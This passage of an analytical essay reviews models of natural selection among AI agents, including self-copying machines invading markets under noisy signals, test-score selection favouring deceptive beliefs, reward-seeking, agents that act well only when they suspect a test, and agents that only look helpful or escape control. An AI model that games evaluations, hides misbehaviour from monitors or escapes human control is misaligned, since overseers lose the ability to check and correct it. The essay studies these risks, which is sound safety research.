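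Accepting human correction is another competitive disadvantage that an agent cannot postpone. In a comment on the 2019 post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill, particularly when rivals can exploit the mistakes. Some plans may also be too complex for people to understand, and therefore to copy.

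Christiano replied that the instructions could be very broad, such as to make money and keep the user in control of it. Wei Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment, to show that the AI would be safe. Christiano answered that the narrow wishes belonged to one step in training, and that the finished AI would draw on the judgement of an even more capable system. That judgement would help the AI keep up with rivals, but a user who cannot follow the AI's plan must trust that it is still gathering resources for the user.

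### Keeping the intention during the wait

Agents that intend to help humans later must also keep that intention until then. While it has no effect on their behavior, selection neither removes nor preserves it. If retraining removed the intention by chance from 1% of the agents that still had it in each generation, and nothing restored it, about 37% would still have it after a hundred generations. A constrained type shrinks about as fast relative to its rivals when the constraint makes it reproduce 1% less in each generation.

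Software has an advantage over animals here because it can compare copies and correct errors, which protects an AI's stored parameters from accidental damage. Error correction does not protect the intention from a developer who retrains the model, or from an AI that redesigns its successor for speed. If a dormant intention used even a little computing power, selection for agents that are cheaper to run could also remove it by accident, as it removed accuracy in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

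Observers would also have trouble telling a patient helper from an agent with no plans to help, because the helper would copy its rival's behaviour while it waited. Customers and developers who wanted to support the helper could not identify it by how it behaved. The helper could show its intention by helping a little now, but it would then give up part of the benefit of waiting. Agents that enforce a norm of helping people could make a similar compromise by sharing less while they are in the minority.

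### Christiano's list of failures

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The table gives the main ones, with manipulation and unequal persuasion in a single row.

| Possible failure | Why people could not match the strategy | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | People may be unable to make powerful AI serve their goals | The most important way the assumption is likely to fail |
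| Changing values | Later generations may want different things | Less worrying, since they may also be wiser |
| Institutions | Organisations that pursue short-term measures may be more effective | A real problem, but institutions are weaker than people for now |
| Human fragility | A rival can threaten people with plague or ruined ecosystems | Machines also depend on vulnerable infrastructure |
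| Persuasion | A rival can manipulate people, or have values that are easier to spread | Isolation would help, but people may not accept it |
| Bargaining | A small minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half | Possibly very serious |
| Recklessness | A rival that does not mind destroying the world can take more risks | Most relevant to technologies that could cause extinction |
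| Short-term preferences | People who care mostly about the present invest less in the future | May give AI a one-time advantage |

A reckless agent can beat a more cautious rival that is just as capable. Suppose two equally capable agents can each attempt a project with a 70% chance of winning the race and a 30% chance of killing everyone. If neither attempts it, each has a 50% chance of winning. An agent that cares only about winning will attempt it, because 70% is better than 50%.

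The constrained agent would rather lose to a rival that leaves people alive than see everyone die. Suppose it values such a defeat at 80% of a victory. Attempting the project first is then worth 70% of a victory, waiting for the rival to attempt it is worth 56%, and giving up immediately is worth 80%, so the agent gives up. It loses the race because of its concern for people, even though it never spent any money on them.

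One reader objected that a hidden rival with 1% of the resources might eliminate everyone else in a surprise attack, after which it would be too late to copy anything. Another replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that people copy each move after seeing it. People could use their greater resources to look for hidden rivals and prevent an attack. This defends the assumption in principle, but people would still have to act on a threat they might not know about.

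Wei Dai thought Christiano's claim about a one-time advantage was "too glib", because people could lose much of the future's potential value even if they lost ground only once. Christiano agreed that people might make serious mistakes about the long term, for example by handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### A race with no finish

An agent that plans to compete first and help humans later needs the competition to end. As long as its resources grow by 20% a period, waiting one more period always lets it give 20% more, so an agent that cared only about the total it gave would never start. A sole winner can start giving without fear that a rival will overtake it. If several agents survive, the first to shift resources from growth to human welfare falls behind the others, unless growth has stopped or they all agree to shift together.

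*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race long enough for selection to determine how the leaders behave. Colonists travel from star to star, build new probes and send them further. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights so far away. The colonists differ in their values and act independently.

The frontier then moves at the highest speed at which each colony founds, on average, at least one new colony. At that speed, only one of a colony's probes succeeds on average. A colony that kept some resources for its inhabitants would launch fewer probes and average less than one success. Its probes would have to travel more slowly to average one, and faster colonists would leave it behind. Hanson expected very few colonists to remain far behind the frontier, and any stragglers to hurry to catch up.

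A 2012 reply is that kind colonists could compete just as hard, with their probes carrying instructions to create good lives once no unclaimed galaxies remained within reach. The instructions would take up very little of a probe's memory. Even if they slowed the probe by one part in a billion, it would be only five light years behind after travelling five billion light years, and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter more. The competition would also have to end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

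The number of generations also matters. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection has many generations to act. Probes that crossed much longer distances would settle space in few generations. But the long-distance model is not designed for maximum speed, and competition might push colonists towards a different strategy.

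Racing first and helping later would fail against agents that value growth for its own sake, whose values Carlsmith calls "locust-like". Most competitors want resources in order to use them, so they could all gain by agreeing not to waste resources in a race. A locust-like agent would gain nothing from such an agreement, and would burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster. A kind agent could match its speed only by burning the galaxies it had hoped to use.

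This matters less if settlers can easily defend what they have claimed. A commenter on the talk gave about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was wary of such confidence about space warfare. But he accepted that searching all possible values for a rival that would win was slightly unfair, since real competition may never produce that rival. He also thought that selection would favor any agent that came to value growth for its own sake, so locust-like values could develop gradually without anyone designing them.

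Carlsmith's remedy is to stop people from creating such agents or keep the agents from growing powerful, although he finds the control this would require frightening. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also expected our descendants' conduct to depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Coordination could protect agents that postpone helping people only if it began before a fast-growing rival got too far ahead.

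## Selection by buyers and evaluators who cannot see everything

Buyers could protect constrained agents without coordinating, by paying less for unconstrained ones, but they would have to know which agents were constrained. Customers can see an agent's price and results but rarely its effects on other people, and developers choose between models partly on test scores. An unconstrained agent may therefore spread even when all these customers and developers would prefer the constrained one.

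### An economy of machines that copy themselves

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled this problem as a market for machines. People own the machines and the electricity that runs them. Each machine turns electricity into output, and its software is a single number, *h*. The machine first uses its output to make *h* copies of itself, software included, and turns the rest into goods for people. Owners decide how much electricity each machine gets, but they cannot change its software. Machines last for one period, so their number stays constant only if each makes one copy on average.

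Suppose *H* machines sharing *E* units of electricity produce 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*) units of output. With 100 machines and 100 units of electricity, each machine produces 2 units. It uses one to replace itself and the other goes to people, who receive 100 units in all, the most this economy can give them. With 300 machines and the same electricity, each machine produces only the 1 unit it needs to replace itself, and people get nothing.

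A machine with *h* = 1 represents the constrained agent, since it gives people everything it does not need to replace itself. A machine with *h* = 1.01 puts slightly more into copies and gives people 0.99 units instead of 1. A market equilibrium of standard machines may be evolutionarily stable or open to invasion by such variants, depending on what buyers know.

### Transparent and opaque machines

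If buyers can read the software, each type of machine has its own price. In the example, a standard machine and a unit of electricity each cost 1. A firm that buys both gets back a new machine and a unit of goods, so it breaks even. Suppose nobody will pay anything for the 1.01 machine. Its owner would spend 1 on electricity and get 0.99 in goods, plus worthless copies. Even an owner who cares only about profit would therefore unplug the machine, and the variant would die out.

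This outcome depends on what buyers expect. If they expect copies of the variant to sell at the standard price, the variant is worth as much as a standard machine, because the extra copies make up for the lost goods. It then gets the same electricity and spreads. Perfect transparency makes a stable, efficient equilibrium possible but does not guarantee it.

If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The 1.01 machine then makes 1.01 copies in every generation, and price does not limit its growth. The efficient equilibrium still exists, but any machine with *h* above 1 can invade it.

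In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines. So many machines share the electricity that each makes just enough to replace itself. No variant can make more than one copy of itself, and a variant that reserves some output for people makes less than one and disappears. Machines and electricity are then worth nothing, and people consume nothing.

### Why precise signals do not prevent the invasion

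In the case that Ely and Szentes consider most realistic, buyers see a noisy signal before they buy a machine. The signal is the number of copies the machine's maker produced, plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction. As long as all machines are standard, signals lie between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and buyers treat every machine in this range alike. Buyers can detect a variant that makes too many copies only when its signal is above 1 + *a*.

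Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the variant, which is that buyers then destroy all the copies it has made. On average, the number of surviving copies is at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. Their equation 9 gives the rate at which this number changes as *h* increases:

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

Here *g* is the density of the error, which measures how likely errors near a given size are. The term with *G* is the gain from making more copies, which counts only when the variant escapes notice. The term with *g* is the loss from more frequent exposure. As *h* approaches 1, the chance of escaping notice approaches 100%, so the gain approaches 1. The loss approaches *g*(*a*), which is zero if errors become steadily rarer towards the limit. The gain is therefore larger than the loss for a small enough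 deviation.

The table shows this for errors of up to 0.1, with likelihood falling linearly from a peak at zero error to nothing at the limit.

| Copies made | Chance of exposure | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |

Going from 1.01 to 1.001 copies cuts the machine's advantage to a tenth but its risk of exposure to a hundredth. With a more precise signal, only smaller deviations succeed, but some always do. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless buyers have perfect information, the only stable equilibrium leaves people with nothing.

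### How long the invasion takes

The theorem does not specify how long the invasion takes, and a precise signal can delay it beyond any practical concern without preventing it. In the table, the machine that makes 1.01 copies gains about 0.5% per generation. If it started as one machine in a million, it would take about 2,800 generations to reach half the population, or 700 years at four generations a year. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the fastest-growing variant would make 1.0001 copies and take about 69,000 years.

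These times assume that buyers destroy every copy they catch. If exposure had no consequences, a machine that made 1.1 copies would go from one in a million to half the population in 145 generations, or about 36 years.

A takeover also need not ruin people immediately. Suppose 1.01 machines have replaced all the standard ones in the example. If owners ran every machine, the population would grow by 1% per generation, and after about 110 generations nothing would be left for people. But if owners could leave surplus machines idle at no cost, people would lose only about 1% of their goods, and it would take many more variants to reduce their consumption to almost nothing. Ely and Szentes say free disposal would not change their analysis qualitatively. But it could give people much more time to react.

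### What breeders, auditors and owners could do

The proof relies on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the 1.01 machine would reveal itself 5% of the time and leave only 0.96 surviving copies on average, so the proof would fail.

It also depends on buyers never doubting a machine whose signal is in the normal range. A breeder could scrap the 10% of machines with the highest signals. With the errors in the table, this would remove 10% of the standard machines but 15% of the 1.01 machines, which would then fall behind by nearly 5% per generation. Selection can therefore work with noisy signals if someone is willing to scrap good machines along with bad ones. No single buyer in the market has a reason to do so, because a machine with a high signal is almost certainly standard.

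Auditors could also examine whole lineages instead of single machines. In the example, one machine's signal is typically off by about 0.04, so a deviation of 0.01 would be hidden by the error. The average signal of 10,000 related machines is typically off by only 0.0004, so the same deviation would be obvious. A variant could then spread only while it was rare. To compute the average, auditors must know which machines are related. This is easy for unmodified copies of one AI model but much harder for open-weight models that many users have altered. Averaging also does not remove errors that affect all the measurements in the same way.

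Owners also have a strong reason to act. When machines make only machines, electricity is free. A firm that could still build one standard machine could run it on as much electricity as it liked and produce almost 4 units of output, nearly 3 of them goods to sell. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that firms can only buy machines made by other machines. Their result applies best to an economy in which people can no longer write the software, or cannot check whether it does what they intended. In late 2026 developers still trained their own models but had difficulty checking them.

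### Selection on test scores

Developers check models largely through tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models populations in which test scores determine which models reproduce. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a signal, which raises or lowers the model's score, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. True value does not directly affect which models reproduce.

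Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2*π*

where *ρ* is the correlation between signal and value. The share is 25% if the two are unrelated, and still about 10% if the correlation is 0.8. After selection, it had risen to about 35% in the runs with no correlation, while a perfect correlation left no deceptive beliefs.

The average final score in these runs stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation, so a developer who looked only at scores could not have told a good test from a useless one.

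In a later version, beliefs came from three clusters, one of them mostly deceptive. With strong selection, letting models acquire new beliefs through mutation raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. But the average true value, already slightly negative, fell a little further as selection became stronger.

Eicher also compared several remedies with a fixed test. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value. Improving evaluators' ability to recognise true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but scores also fell. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value while leaving scores about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

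The beliefs in this simulation are only pairs of numbers, and harmful models never lose customers, so the percentages are weak evidence about real AI systems. But harmful beliefs spread in the simulation without any deliberate deception, simply because they score well, so evaluators cannot rely on finding bad intentions before the damage is done.

### Traits that spread along with a reward

Selection can also change traits that nobody chose. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, it lowered accuracy. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, training that makes a model's highly rewarded answers more likely.

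They treat a model's possible answers as a population and describe its changes with the Price equation, which George Price introduced into evolutionary biology in 1970:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω* Δ*s*)

*T* is the average level of a trait, *s* is how strongly an answer shows it, and *ω* is the factor by which one training step changes the answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait become more likely. The other term covers changes in *s* for a given answer, and is zero for any trait that an observer can identify from the text alone. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering. If a training step multiplies their probability by 1.02 and that of the others by 0.98, the covariance is 0.01, and the flattering share rises from 50% to 51%.

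Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it ignored them. With four answers to choose from, a hint that is right half the time is better than a guess, so rewarding only correct answers still trained the model to follow hints.

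A human-welfare constraint could become more or less common in the same way. Soubki and colleagues suggest deducting points for unwanted traits, but a penalty works only on traits the scorer can detect, and it may reward agents that only appear to comply.

The Price equation accounts for past changes but does not forecast future ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with a toy model. If training consists of 1,000 rounds spread over 100 kinds of task, a trick that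 works on only one kind is reinforced in about ten rounds, while reward-seeking can be reinforced in all 1,000. Reward-seeking can therefore take over even if it is much rarer at the start.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. The LessWrong user vigji tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Such reward-seeking would be particularly dangerous for the human-welfare constraint, because a model that protects people only when its grader wants it to has no reason to protect them in other situations.

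### Environments that sometimes reward good conduct

Tests can preserve good conduct even if they reward it only occasionally. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage in which all copies face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of these, and copies that chose the other leave no descendants. If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations, a copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest if 20% of its copies follow the rule, although the average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

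A sandbox that rewards only task completion favours the lineage that ignores the rule, but that lineage fails once conduct matters. The theoretical model assumes that all copies that made the wrong choice fail together. This is close to what happens when a developer withdraws a whole model family after a scandal, but not to what happens when a customer cancels one contract.

Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that learn from experience how often each choice earns a reward. Suppose that people rewarded following a rule of conduct in 900 of the first 1,000 cases and doing the task in the other 100, and that the agent chooses in the same proportions. After 100 more cases in which only the task was rewarded, the agent would choose the task about 18% of the time instead of 10%. After 800 such cases, it would choose the task as often as the rule. A built-in prohibition would prevent this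 shift, but later experience could not correct the prohibition if the rule were wrong.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods become less reliable if agents can tell when someone is testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

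A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. Evaluators could compare the tests in which the model raised this possibility with those in which it did not, but the second group would provide little data. It would include only 400 of 10,000 tests, and if the model misbehaved in 1% of those, evaluators would see four incidents. They would also need to know whether the model had considered the possibility without mentioning it.

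An agent that followed the constraint only during tests would avoid most of the constraint's cost. If the constraint costs 2% of income and tests make up 1% of the agent's work, the cost falls to about 0.02% of income. The agent would grow almost as fast as an openly unconstrained rival and pass the tests that eliminate the rival. Stricter testing would increase its advantage, much as attempts to delete feral AIs favour the copies that are hardest to find.

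Audits of whole lineages would also fail if every agent in a lineage behaved well whenever it suspected a test. Ely and Szentes assume that the signal reflects what a machine actually does, apart from random error, but in this case 10,000 tests would only measure more precisely how the agents behave when they suspect one. Records of ordinary use, such as the 8,600 coding sessions that Zhang examined, are less vulnerable to this problem. However, they show only misconduct that leaves a trace, and by the time anyone reads them the agent is already at work.

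## When human support makes helping humans pay

Buyers can rarely judge an agent fully before they use it, but people can respond to what it has already done. If they keep supporting the agents that have helped them and withdraw support from the rest, that support may make up for what an agent loses by helping. Many cooperating species depend on such support, and biologists have measured its effects in plants.

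### Soybeans and their root bacteria

Soybeans get nitrogen from rhizobia, bacteria that live in nodules on their roots. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could spend on growth. Several bacterial lineages usually live on one plant, so a lineage that converts little can save energy while the others keep the plant healthy. An AI lineage that gives people nothing is in the same position if other lineages make its customers richer.

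In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues tested whether soybeans withhold support from bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen. They replaced the air around a normally cooperative strain with argon and oxygen, which cut its nitrogen output to an estimated 1% of normal. They did this to whole plants, to one half of a root system and to single nodules. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about 50%. Within 48 hours their nodules let in less oxygen, so the plants may have punished the bacteria by restricting it. The researchers calculated that the bacteria still had enough nitrogen for their own growth, so simple starvation is an unlikely explanation.

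Not every experiment has found such sanctions. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) reports no evidence that plants rewarded better bacteria once nodules had formed. The plants seemed instead to recognise good partners early, from their signals. Bacteria could exploit this by sending the right signal and then giving the plant little benefit, much as an AI agent can pass a test and behave differently afterwards.

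Plants also have trouble telling partners apart. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave peas pairs of bacterial strains that differed only in how much nitrogen they supplied. A strain that supplied about 30% of the normal amount kept more of its nitrogen-fixing cells when paired with a strain that supplied nothing than when paired with a good one. The peas' response to a strain therefore depended on which other strain was available. But when a good strain and a useless one shared a nodule, the peas treated both as ineffective. People face a similar problem when several AI agents work on one product and only the combined result is visible.

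Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) note in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that a host using sanctions must detect even a slightly worse partner if that partner can gain by diverting resources to its own reproduction. Buyers in Ely and Szentes's market of machines face the same difficulty with tiny deviations.

### Shared failures and who repairs them

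Lo and Zhao apply the idea of selective support to AI. The instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can disable all of them at once. People then do much of the work of restoring them. If people favour the instances that have helped them, an agent that gives up income to help them in normal times is better protected in a crisis.

In the model, a shared failure occurs in each generation with probability *p*. Each instance either uses a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to copy itself. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their support. In generations without a failure, people may also give rewards, with the same accuracy.

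The table shows how many copies an average instance leaves. Here *m* is the normal output of an instance that gives nothing, and *B* is the reward as a fraction of *m*. *H* is the number of copies that human restoration adds, and *A* is the number that an instance can save by repairing itself.

| Instance | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people | *sH* + *A* | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
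| Does not help | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

Only the difference between the rows affects competition. After a failure, a helpful instance leaves *rH* more copies than an unhelpful one, where *r* = 2*s* − 1. In a normal generation, it gains *mrB* and loses *mc*. If people choose at random, *s* is 0.5 and *r* is zero, so helping brings no advantage no matter how much the agents depend on people.

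### When rewards cover the cost

If people target their support better than chance and *rB* is at least *c*, helping is no net disadvantage in normal generations and is an advantage after failures. Selection then favours lineages in which every instance helps. If a constraint puts agents at a 10% disadvantage, a 10% reward is enough when people never make mistakes. The reward must be 11.1% if people are 95% accurate, and 20% if they are 75% accurate.

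Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, under which kin selection favors helping when relatedness multiplied by the recipient's benefit exceeds the helper's loss. Hendrycks used that rule to rule out kinship as a reason for AIs to help people.

In the new condition, targeting accuracy replaces relatedness, and the relevant benefit is what people give back. The condition does not include the value of the help to people, so an agent that saves a thousand lives gains no more than one that saves a single life, unless people reward it more.

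### Help as insurance

Helping can survive even if people offer no rewards in normal times and only restore agents after failures. A lineage then does best when some of its instances help and others don't. Lo and Zhao call the fraction that help the aligned share, and give the value that selection favours as

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/*r*

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The formula applies when *s* is above 0.5.

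The first term, the hedge, is the value of helping as insurance. It rises with the frequency of failures and falls with the cost of the constraint. Suppose failures occur in one generation in 20 on average (*p* = 0.05), the constraint costs 10% (*c* = 0.10), people target perfectly, and agents cannot repair themselves. The hedge is then 0.50, and nothing reduces it. The table compares lineages over 100 generations with five failures, assuming each restored instance leaves one copy.

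| Instances that help | Output in a normal generation, compared with giving nothing | Instances restored after a failure | Final size, compared with the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None | Extinct |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 97.5% | 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 75% | 60% |
| All | 90% | All | 19% |

The lineage that never helps humans grows fastest until the first failure destroys it. The lineage in which every instance helps loses nothing in the failures, but helping slows its growth in the other 95 generations.

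The other two terms, leakage and substitution, reduce the value of this insurance. Leakage is restoration that reaches unhelpful instances by mistake. Substitution is the protection a lineage gets from repairing itself. The next table again uses *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair as a fraction of human capacity (*A*/*H*) | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured aligned share |
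|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |

At 95% accuracy, selection stops favouring any help once self-repair reaches about 42% of human capacity. At that point, agents may still need people for most of their recovery, but they no longer gain enough from helping. If accuracy falls below about 74%, even a lineage that cannot repair itself does best by giving no help.

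The constraint is much more robust when it puts agents at a smaller disadvantage. With a 2% disadvantage and 95% accuracy, selection would favour help from every instance even if self-repair matched human capacity. Rare failures make the constraint less robust. If failures occurred in one generation out of 100 and the disadvantage were 10%, restoration alone could sustain an aligned share of at most 10%.

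The mixed lineages in these examples depend on copies acting independently. A developer that trains a constraint into a model will often want every copy to follow it, and Lo and Zhao also consider copies that all act alike. Selection then favours either full help or none. In the running example, with 95% accuracy and no self-repair, it favours full help. It switches to favouring none once self-repair reaches about 9% of human capacity, compared with 42% for independent copies. Uniform behaviour therefore strengthens the constraint while agents depend heavily on people, but selection stops favouring help sooner as that dependence falls.

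### Three ways the support can fail

A small improvement in repair technology could abruptly end a lineage's help to people, because the lineage can also spend money on its own repair capacity. At 95% accuracy, an instance that gives a tenth of its income to people gains an extra 0.9*H* copies after a failure, or 0.09*H* for each 1% of income. If spending 1% on backups and spare hardware added only 0.08*H*, selection would still favour helping people, but at 0.10*H* it would favour no help at all. The lineage would still spend about 4.5% of its income on protection, nearly the same as before, but none of it would go to people.

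Growth in the number of agents can weaken human support for them without any new technology. Suppose that human repair capacity is fixed and that self-repair starts at 5% of it per instance. Selection then favours an aligned share of about 39%. If the AI population grows about eight and a half times, each instance's portion of human repair shrinks so much that selection favours giving humans no help. Lo and Zhao prove that this loss eventually becomes permanent where agents can keep growing without human restoration. Otherwise, later failures can reduce the population and make human support valuable again.

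This dilution applies more to some kinds of repair than to others. Engineers can replace only a limited number of broken machines a day, but one software patch can restore every copy of a model.

People may also stop targeting their support. Checking which agents have behaved well takes effort, but the benefits of better agents may also reach people who don't check, which makes targeting a public good. Lo and Zhao model a population in which some people check and others support agents at random. In the running example, if those who check are right 95% of the time, they must make up more than 54% of the population for selection to favour any help from AI. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who check always do worse than people who don't, so checking eventually disappears.

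Checking whether agents help people can sustain itself if those who check get enough of the benefit, for instance because an agent funds clinics only in towns that favour it. Even then, enough people must already be checking, because agents help little when few people check, and those few gain almost nothing. As more people check, agents help more and checking becomes more worthwhile.

Plants have a stronger incentive to check their partners than customers have to check AI agents. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues use a model to show that sanctions can benefit the individual plant that imposes them. A plant that moves resources from a root nodule that supplies little nitrogen to one that supplies more keeps the extra nitrogen. When a customer drops an AI agent because it harms strangers, the customer has the trouble of switching and the strangers get the benefit.

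Even so, crops may be losing the ability to choose good partners. *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions* describes an experiment by Kiers and others with six soybean cultivars from 60 years of breeding. When good and poor rhizobia were both present, the newer cultivars fell further short of their full yield than the older ones. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* discusses the hypothesis that breeding in nitrogen-rich soils relaxed selection for this ability. People could likewise lose the skill of judging AI systems if they seemed not to need it for a long time.

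### Enough help for people to survive

The aligned share that suits an AI lineage may be too small for people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that other AI activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, people need an aligned share above

harm / (benefit + harm)

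where each quantity is measured per unit of AI activity. If the harm is half as large as the benefit, the required share is one third. If the two are equal, it is one half.

In the running example with 95% accuracy and no self-repair, the favoured share is 0.45, but it falls below one third once self-repair passes about 11% of human capacity. Between 11% and 42%, the constraint survives competition but does not do enough for people. If the AI population can also outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually declines towards zero.

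To see how demanding the requirement is, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of failure rates, costs, accuracy and required shares from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some help in 7.9% of the combinations and enough help in 2.4%. Adding a normal reward of 20% raised the share with enough help to 36.4%. These results suggest that regular, well-aimed rewards would protect people far better than help after rare failures. The percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows how likely each combination is.

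Dependence can protect people even when agents help too little. If a lineage cannot repair itself at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer instances. Later failures then reduce the number of AIs, and the harm falls. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions AI cannot drive the human population to zero. Butler was right about dependence to this extent, although people are protected here because the machines cannot repair themselves, not because they are kind.

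When AI systems can repair themselves well enough, that protection disappears and the outcome can depend on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, 52% reached the required aligned share within ten human generations. In one success, five failures struck the AI population during the first human generation. This gave people time to grow in number and increase their repair capacity, which made helping them more valuable. In a run with only one early failure, the AI population grew too quickly and the human population declined.

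### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

People can also limit the copying of agents they judge to be unhelpful, by denying them computing power or banning their deployment. Instead of helping people, an agent can spend resources on looking helpful or on copying itself through channels that people do not control. Lo and Zhao compare these responses in an example where people misjudge 10% of the agents that use neither tactic. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what an unpenalised, unconstrained agent would achieve.

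| Response | Its cost | Copying cut by 10% | Copying cut by 30% | Copying cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule | None | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Helps people | 10% | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Only looks helpful | 15% | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escapes control | 20% | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Helping people wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, agents lose less from it than they would from the constraint. A stronger penalty does so much damage to helpful agents whom people misjudge that agents that have spent resources to avoid all penalties overtake them.

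Better judgement and better auditing would both widen this range. If people misjudged 30% of agents instead of 10%, no penalty would work. If looking helpful put an agent at a 20% disadvantage, as escape does, helping would still win under the maximum penalty. Lo and Zhao cite as evidence that the danger is real an experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a model learned to hide its misbehaviour when training strongly penalised misbehaviour in its visible reasoning.

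Control also requires people who can manage without AI, since a society that depends on its agents cannot easily restrict them. Staying independent puts people at a disadvantage and helps them mainly when AI systems fail. Lo and Zhao find that selection among people favours an independent share equal to the probability of AI failure in a human generation divided by the loss from staying independent. With a 10% chance of failure and a 30% loss, one third of people would stay independent. If a fully independent population could impose a 50% penalty on agents, this one could impose about 17%, too little to enforce a constraint that causes agents a 20% loss. More reliable AI would reduce the penalty further.

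### After controls end

Penalties can make nearly every agent helpful, but Lo and Zhao find that this does not determine the long-run result. Once the penalties stop, the population moves towards the aligned share that the remaining human support favours, provided a lineage with that share still exists. If selection favours no help, the least helpful lineage present takes over. Agents that only looked helpful need not change, because they were already spending everything on themselves.

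Suppose that people support agents at random, that the constraint reduces an agent's relative growth by 5% per AI generation, and that failures are rare. With 50 AI generations in one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful agents to unconstrained ones falls to about 7.7% of its starting value. If fully helpful agents began as 99% of the population, they would make up 88% after one human generation and 37% after two.

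Well-targeted restoration slows the decline. In three simulated cases where people kept restoring agents selectively after control ended, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation. The long-run shares were only 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, but at two AI generations a year, the population typically took between 300 and 1,100 years to get close to them. In one of these cases, help would eventually have fallen below what people needed, but an observer would have seen little sign of this for decades.

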